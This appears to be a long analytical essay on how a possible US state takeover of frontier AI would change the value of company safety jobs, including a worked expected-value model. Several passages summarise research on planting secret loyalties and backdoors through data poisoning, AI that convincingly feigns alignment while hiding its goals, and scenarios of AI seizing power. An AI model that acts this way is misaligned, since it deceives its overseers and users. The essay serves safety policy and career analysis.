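But officials' attitudes can change quickly. Some in the Trump administration distrusted outside evaluators because many of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. By September the president was endorsing outside audits (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). By then OpenAI's agents had carried out several widely reported hacks, an election was approaching, and more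 than seven in ten voters in one poll preferred candidates who wanted stricter limits on AI.

A classified project would face much less of that pressure. Voters can't demand an audit after an incident they never hear about, and members of Congress with clearances could not easily discuss it in public. The dissent channel and the board would therefore be more important in a secret project than in an open one.

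### Keeping safety research public

Secrecy would also weaken the research. A state project with no domestic competitor would gain little by publishing its safety work, and officials might fear that a paper on alignment would help China build better models. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that developers publish their alignment methods but keep secret their methods for making models more capable. If a method improves both alignment and capabilities, they would remove the most sensitive details before publishing it and accept that some useful information might still leak. The essay quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who expects that government limits on publishing would lead some researchers to work elsewhere.

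The compromise would be hard to apply to many important methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, also made chatbots much more useful. A security officer deciding whether to release a paper on a similar method would have little to gain from approving it. Researchers could agree in advance which kinds of safety results are harmless to publish, so that officials don't have to decide during an emergency.

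### Unacceptably dangerous, but easier to stop

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are much more pessimistic. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. They describe a US national project in which the government races to build advanced AI and uses it to gain control over AI development worldwide. They think the government is likely to try this, and call the strategy unacceptably dangerous.

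The project would have to avoid seven kinds of failure: losing its lead, letting dangerous abilities spread, provoking a war, running into limits in hardware or software, building misaligned AI, failing to turn its AI into a decisive advantage, and letting someone use it to seize power. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, permanent bad government and losing control of AI as high. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders as low, because a central project could restrict access.

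Barnett and Scher worry most about the plan to automate AI research. Developers might create a misaligned system without knowing it, since an advanced AI could convincingly pretend to be aligned. Problems take time to notice and solve, and some might need decades, so a project in a race would tend to solve only the easy ones. Barnett and Scher would prefer governments to build the means to stop frontier development everywhere, and then to stop it until researchers know how to continue safely.

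How far to accept this verdict depends largely on how hard alignment is. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and gives more weight to the risk of a small group taking power. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the difficulty as unknown and wants the project to find out. A careful national project could succeed with methods like today's if alignment proves fairly easy. If it is as hard as Barnett and Scher believe, the project's most important safety decision would be to stop development.

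Stopping development might be simpler for a national project than for several companies, because fewer developers would have to agree. The project could then use its staff and money to enforce a worldwide halt. But its leaders would have to recognise the danger and give up the advantage they were pursuing. A convincing demonstration that a model was hiding its goals might do more to persuade them than a modest improvement in alignment, which could reassure them too much.

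Barnett and Scher nevertheless want researchers to prepare for a national project. They suggest improving companies' current safety teams, evaluations and commitments so that the project inherits better versions. They also recommend writing detailed research plans that automated researchers could start on immediately, because human experts would have very little time once those systems arrived.

### Security and secret loyalties

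Some safety work would be valuable whether companies or a government trained the decisive system. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* gives the examples of better information security and reliable ways to stop AI from having secret loyalties. Whoever holds the weights needs to protect them from theft. Barnett and Scher add that protecting weights and methods would help enforce a global halt, because fewer people would be able to continue AI development in secret.

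A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person, company or state without telling its users or auditors. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss if they see only the models' answers. The paper also cites a publicly deployed frontier model that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

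An attacker might plant a hidden loyalty in a model by slipping examples into its training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attacks by foreign hackers, insiders and a misaligned AI. A government laboratory would face all of these, and a successful attack on the only frontier project would affect every model built from it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that researchers can develop defences by building models with hidden loyalties and testing which existing methods detect them.

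Officials would probably welcome a test that could expose an AI system's loyalty to China or to a former supplier. The Pentagon has already complained that Claude might contain backdoors. Officials might be less keen on a test that could expose loyalty to the president or the head of the project, though outsiders would need that test most. Before the project began, Congress would have to give several independent bodies the right to run such tests, because the project's leaders might not grant it later.

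### Relying on a company's goodwill

Some safety work at companies depends on a few managers continuing to cooperate. A team might persuade its chief executive to pause at a certain threshold, or to give alignment researchers a fixed share of the company's chips. A government takeover could quickly end either arrangement.

Companies' goodwill can also fail without a takeover. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy implied that the company would pause if it could not show that a model was safe, but by late 2024 the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was pulling ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its "flagship safety pledge", according to a Time headline in the references of *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than most of its competitors, so other companies' promises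 are unlikely to be much more reliable.

A published test or a security tool that several organisations use is less fragile than goodwill, because no single manager can withdraw it. Goodwill can still help to produce these things. While a company is cooperating, its safety staff can ask it to release their testing tools, let outside auditors learn its systems, or write a pause rule into its government contracts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the White House accord suggests Congress or regulators might later make its controls compulsory. A company that had already tested those controls could show legislators how to write them into law.

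## How should the chance of a state takeover change the value put on a company safety job?

Safety researchers who have discussed this publicly mostly expect a company's staff to lose influence if a government takes over, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to work somewhere else.

### After the handover

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, listed what a frontier developer needs to get done. The essay gives Bowman's own view and does not commit the company to anything. It divides the work into three periods. In the first, AI cannot yet replace people in jobs they can do remotely. The company's top priority is perhaps to stay close to the frontier, because its safety research depends on having the best models. In the second, AI can do those jobs, including AI research, and the company uses it to fully solve the core problems of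 alignment. The third begins when models are superhuman in most ways, and Bowman lists no tasks for it. By then, governments would probably be so involved that Anthropic no longer had to make major decisions alone, and it would already have made its most important ones.

If Bowman is right, a company safety job is valuable mainly for what it achieves before the government takes charge. But the plan depends on the company solving alignment before that happens. A takeover in the second period would interrupt research that the rest of the plan relies on, and the order against Fable 5 showed that officials may act before models are superhuman.

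One reader objected online that handing superhuman AI to the government is not much of a plan. Officials who take charge will ask for advice, so the government may end up using the proposals researchers write now. The reader wanted companies to describe an acceptable end point. For example, they could build AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough to take over the research, then wait at least three years before building anything much smarter.

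Another reader expected individual researchers and Anthropic to lose a lot of influence once governments became heavily involved. Officials would probably consult technical experts, but they would also listen to people in Washington with long-standing national security contacts who knew comparatively little about frontier AI.

Both readers could be right, because a company can lose the authority to decide and still supply the plan, much as Szilard did in the early uranium programme. A researcher who still works at a company can also write a plan with little effort, but it is difficult to get it to an official who will read it when it matters.

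Bowman's essay also contains a useful test of whether a company's safety rules would survive a takeover, though Bowman designed it for other companies. In the test, another developer adopts the rules and has them applied by someone who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. Good rules would still make that developer behave safely, or at least make its failures obvious. A sceptical general running a state project would be in much the same position. Bowman doubts that any company's rules can pass this test until widely trusted outside organisations exist to judge whether a developer has followed them.

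### Five levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how hard the people in charge would try to avoid building misaligned AI.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
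| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt put the risk that AI would seize power from people at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concluded that safety efforts should focus mostly on Plans C and D, in which company leaders and staff have the most influence. This argument for company jobs is weaker for someone who expects the government to take control.

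State control also doesn't imply political will for safety. A government could take over every frontier company and then race, leaving a few worried researchers with hardly any computing power. Those researchers would be in Plan D, but working for the government. So a researcher has to consider how careful a state project would be as well as how likely it is.

Greenblatt later co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors recommend this course but do not predict it. In one alternative, Plan B, the US government merges the main American laboratories into one project under the president and sabotages China's AI programme. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that five of the authors put the chance of Plan B at 8% to 15% and the chance of Plan D, a race at nearly full speed,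 at 25% to 50%.

Eli Lifland, one of the five, estimated a 50% chance of keeping misaligned AI from taking power under Plan B and 25% under Plan D, but had little confidence in the exact figures. By these estimates, a merged national project would be safer than a race and less likely to happen. The estimates don't cover every state-led project, though. A government could direct one favoured company's training run without sabotaging anyone, and could do so before 2029, when the plans in the comparison begin.

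### Staying or leaving

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, argued for staying inside even a careless company. He imagined a developer whose leaders pay lip service to AI risk and whose staff includes ten people who take misalignment seriously. He argued that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from that company, and that every major developer should have at least some staff like them.

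If that is true of a careless company, it could also be true of a careless government project. A few researchers who stayed through a takeover might matter more than their loss of formal authority suggests. But Shlegeris assumed a company that gives employees a fair amount of freedom to start projects. A classified programme could easily allow less freedom, and a team that lost its security clearances could do nothing.

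Others have argued that more company staff should move into government. People at the companies have already thought a lot about AGI, and competition limits what they can get their employers to change. Officials are less sure what to do, so someone who can explain a specific danger to national security staff might have more influence than they would at a company. This argument became more common in 2024, after a group of safety-minded employees left OpenAI.

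The main worry about this advice is that the most concerned people would leave first, and companies would end up with almost nobody who took the risks seriously. That is a good argument against everyone leaving, but a weak one against a few more people leaving a company with a large safety team. Too many people probably stay at companies already, because companies pay more, hire faster and have less bureaucracy.

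### Putting numbers on the choice

None of these authors gives a formula for how the chance of a takeover should affect the value of a job. The following simple model is this reference's own:

**value = E + V[(1 − p)(c + (1 − c)s) + pkτ]**

The letters have these meanings:

- E is the benefit of the job before anyone trains the decisive system, such as making current products safer. It can be negative if the job speeds up dangerous AI development.
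- V is the value the researcher's work would have if their own company trained the decisive system. It should count only the difference the researcher makes, since the company could have hired somebody else.
- p is the chance that a state-led project trains the decisive system.
- c is the chance that the researcher's company trains it if no state does.
- s is the share of V that would survive if a rival company trained it, for example because the rival had adopted a published method.
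- τ, the Greek letter tau, is the carry-over to a state-led project.
- k is how much safety work matters in a state-led project compared with a company one. If it matters equally, k is 1.

The last two are easy to confuse. A project that never receives a company's monitoring software has a low τ, and one that runs the software but ignores its warnings has a low k.

The formula combines the value of the work in three possible futures. If no state steps in, either the researcher's company trains the system, with probability c, and the work has its full value, or a rival trains it and the work has only a share s of that value. If a state steps in, the work has value kτ. The model assumes that there is one decisive system and that somebody trains it, so it overstates the differences between employers if several comparable systems arrive together.

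Suppose E is 0, k is 1, the company has a 30% chance of training the decisive system if no state does, and 20% of the value of its safety work would reach a rival. With no chance of a takeover, the part in square brackets is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the job is worth 44% of what it would be if the company were certain to train the decisive system.

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 30%. The futures without a takeover contribute 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.308, and the future with one contributes 0.3τ.

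| Carry-over (τ) | Calculation | Result | Change from 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.308 + 0.015 | 0.323 | −27% |
| 0.3 | 0.308 + 0.090 | 0.398 | −10% |
| 0.6 | 0.308 + 0.180 | 0.488 | +11% |

A 30% chance of a takeover therefore makes less difference than it might seem. Even if nothing carried over, this part of the job's value would fall by 30%, because a takeover wouldn't happen in the other 70% of futures. The job's overall value would also fall less if the job did a lot of good before the takeover. If E were half of V, the 27% loss in the first row would shrink to 12%.

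The value rises in the last row because a takeover replaces not only futures in which the researcher's company wins and the work has its full value, but also futures in which a rival wins and most of that value is lost. Safety work at a company that will probably lose the race may therefore be worth more if a government takes over and uses 60% of it.

### Who loses most?

To find the break-even point, set the value with a takeover risk equal to the value without one:

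1. (1 − p)(c + (1 − c)s) + pkτ = c + (1 − c)s
2. Subtract the right-hand side from both sides and simplify, which gives p[kτ − (c + (1 − c)s)] = 0.
3. So, if p is not zero, kτ = c + (1 − c)s.

The chance of a takeover affects how much a researcher gains or loses, but not which of the two happens. With the numbers above, a researcher gains if kτ is above 0.44 and loses if it is below.

The threshold is higher for someone at the company likely to lead, because the job is worth more to begin with and there is more to lose. If c is 0.6 and s is still 0.2, the break-even point is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

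| Carry-over (τ) | Value with a takeover risk, c = 0.3 | Change | Value with a takeover risk, c = 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.323 | −0.117 | 0.491 | −0.189 |
| 0.3 | 0.398 | −0.042 | 0.566 | −0.114 |
| 0.6 | 0.488 | +0.048 | 0.656 | −0.024 |

Jobs at the likely leader lose the most value in every row, but they are still worth more than the same jobs at the other company. The gap narrows from 0.24 to 0.168. A researcher who joined a company mainly because it was likely to win the race should therefore give that reason less weight, and give more weight to differences such as whether the company publishes its safety methods.

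The comparison is unfair to the leader in one respect, because a government might well build its project around the company that is ahead. Suppose that 60% of a company's safety work would carry over if the government chose that company, and 10% if it chose another. If each company's chance of being chosen equals its chance of winning without a takeover, the expected carry-over is 40% for the leader and 25% for the other company. The leader's job is then worth 0.596 and the other company's job 0.383, a loss of about 12% or 13% for each.

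But a leading company that had quarrelled with officials might have only a 10% chance of being chosen. Its carry-over would then be 0.15, and a safety job there would be worth 0.521, a loss of 23%. For staff at Anthropic, the company's fight with the Pentagon could therefore matter more than its position in the race, unless officials decide they need its models anyway.

### Would a state project make safety work more important?

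The multiplier k is probably the hardest number to estimate. The table shows how much it matters when p and c are both 0.3.

| k | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.398 |
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.398 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.488 | 0.668 |

A project with the safeguards that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would probably have a k above 1, while a hurried one whose managers overlooked awkward test results would have a k below 1.

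A careful project with plenty of time might also have less need for safety work done years earlier at a company. According to Hamamoto, AI 2040's comparison of plans allows for about 200 researcher-years of safety work in the race under Plan D and a million under the international agreement in Plan A. One more researcher-year would be a much larger share of the Plan D total. So k could be low in a very good project as well as a very bad one, and inherited safety work might matter most in a project that was willing to use it but had little time to produce its own.

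Even doubling k makes little difference when hardly anything carries over. For the researcher in the first example to break even, k would have to be 8.8 if τ is 0.05, or about 1.5 if τ is 0.3. A k of 1.5 seems possible for a project with strong independent oversight.

For some work, k could be negative. A method that makes a model reliably obey its controller would help a responsible government avoid an accident, but it would also help a president or general who wanted to seize power. If k were −0.5 and τ were 0.6, the result would fall to 0.218, and a high carry-over would make things worse. A corrupt chief executive could misuse the same method, so this danger also applies to company projects and would lower V. Tests for secret loyalties seem less open to such misuse, because they make it harder for anyone to control a model secretly.

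### Why the averages can mislead

The examples so far treat the inputs as independent, but events that determine one input would often affect another. The timing of a takeover is the clearest case. A late takeover would probably keep more of a company's work but leave officials less time to act on a bad safety result, so τ would be high when k was low.

Suppose a takeover is equally likely to be early or late. In an early takeover, k is 1.5 and τ is 0.1, so kτ is 0.15. In a late one, k is 0.5 and τ is 0.5, so kτ is 0.25. The average k is 1 and the average τ is 0.3, as in the earlier example. Multiplying those averages gives 0.30, but the average of kτ is 0.20, which lowers the result from 0.398 to 0.368.

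k and τ could also rise together. A government that cared about safety might both keep the company's safety team and listen to it, while a careless one might do neither. If k and τ were 1.5 and 0.5 in the first case and 0.5 and 0.1 in the second, the average of kτ would be 0.40 and the result 0.428. A researcher who wants a realistic estimate should therefore work out kτ for a few specific takeover scenarios and then average the results.

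The chance of a takeover may also depend on who is ahead. A company with a large lead looks more likely to build the decisive system, but it is also an obvious target, and its lead gives officials a more urgent reason to take it over. If so, p would be higher in the futures where the leader's staff expected to have the most influence, and their jobs would lose more value than the tables show.

### Do safety warnings invite a takeover?

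Safety staff may make a takeover more likely. Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected partners, which meant accepting that some abilities are too important to treat as ordinary products. The Cairo Review argues that this concedes the central premise behind state control. It says much the same of OpenAI's safety framework, under which dangerous abilities trigger stronger controls. Once a company has said that a model needs restricted access and constant monitoring, officials can reasonably ask why a private company should be in charge of that access and monitoring.

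A reader of *AI 2040*, commenting below AI Futures Project's announcement, doubted that politicians would leave superintelligence in private hands if they came to believe it was as dangerous as *AI 2040* says. AI companies are unpopular, and a takeover is a simpler election promise than a treaty with China.

Warnings could also remove one obstacle to a takeover. Some forecasters and experts in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* thought the government might not act quickly because AI could pass an important threshold without attracting attention. A convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability would attract that attention. The Cairo Review lists such a threshold among its triggers for tighter state control, especially if the company itself admits that general release would be unsafe.

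The argument does not show that a warning must lead to nationalization, since alarmed politicians have also asked for audits, licences and a pause. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that the United States could use its lead to build an international AI safety body that might include China. According to the Cairo Review, this could give both governments a way to discuss dangerous models before either decides it must take control alone. A warning's effect probably depends a lot on which proposals are ready when it arrives, which gives researchers another reason to attach a recommendation to a frightening result.

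In the model, a warning that raised the chance of a takeover by two percentage points would hardly affect the value of the researcher's own job. With a carry-over of 0.3, the job would lose 0.003 of V at the first company and 0.008 at the leader. If the same warning also made a state project take safety 10% more seriously, raising k from 1 to 1.1, the job would gain 0.009. So losing personal influence is a poor reason to keep quiet. The warning's effects on everyone else are much larger and depend on whether a state project would be better for the world than the companies it replaced.

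### Company, government or outside

The same approach can compare different kinds of employer. Each job needs two estimates, one of the work's value if a company trains the decisive system and one of its value if a state does. The figures below are invented, and 1 is again the full value of the work at the winning company. The company job is the one from the first example, with a carry-over of 0.3. The independent evaluator has worse access to models but can work with whoever is in charge. The government researcher has little influence over companies but a lot over a state project.

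| Job | If a company trains it | If a state trains it | Value at p = 0.1 | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.426 | 0.398 | 0.356 |
| Independent evaluator | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Government | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.285 | 0.420 |

The company job is best when the chance of a takeover is below about 29%, the independent job when it is between about 29% and 56%, and the government job above that. But this order is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the company job's carry-over were 0.4 instead of 0.3, it would beat the independent job whenever the chance of a takeover was below 100%. Most people's uncertainty about these numbers is larger than the differences between the jobs, so they should usually choose based on their skills and the particular role they have been offered.

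The table also leaves out the main attraction of government work, which is that an official can change how much of other people's work a state project uses. Suppose 100 company researchers each do work worth V, and an official arranges for the project to keep their tests and data, raising the carry-over of their work by one percentage point. With a 30% chance of a takeover, this adds 0.3 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.3 of V, about three-quarters of the value of one company job in the first example. The official would still have to be in office when the takeover happened, and the short tenures of recent directors of the government's testing centre suggest that this is far from certain. If the chance of still being in office were one in three, the gain would fall to 0.1 of V.

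Foreign researchers who cannot get a clearance don't really have this choice. Publishing research or working for an independent organisation would protect more of their influence. Large holdings of company shares could be a problem for an American who hopes to move into government later, because governments and independent evaluators may worry about a conflict of interest. The terms of leaving matter too. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company.

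Government hiring is slow, so somebody who wants to move to a government job can keep doing useful work at a company until they have an offer with a start date. They should be more reluctant to leave a company with very few safety staff. At Anthropic, which has many, one more person adds less, as a commenter on *Ten people on the inside* pointed out. Cloud companies, which host the training runs, are a less obvious place to work. According to The Cairo Review, control over releases may end up divided among cloud companies, AI developers and the government, so a safety researcher at a cloud company might keep some influence whoever directs the training.

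A researcher's choice of project within a company can matter more than the risk of a takeover. Shlegeris suggests that if the leading developer is irresponsible, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can import. A government could also use such research more easily. If this work raised both s and τ to 0.5, a job at the company in the first example would be worth 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.605, even with a 30% chance of a takeover. The researcher would gain about 0.2 by choosing it, roughly five times the loss from takeover risk in the original example. Work that others can use is often less closely fitted to the company's own models, and so less useful to the company, but it would have to be about a third less valuable before the original project became the better choice.
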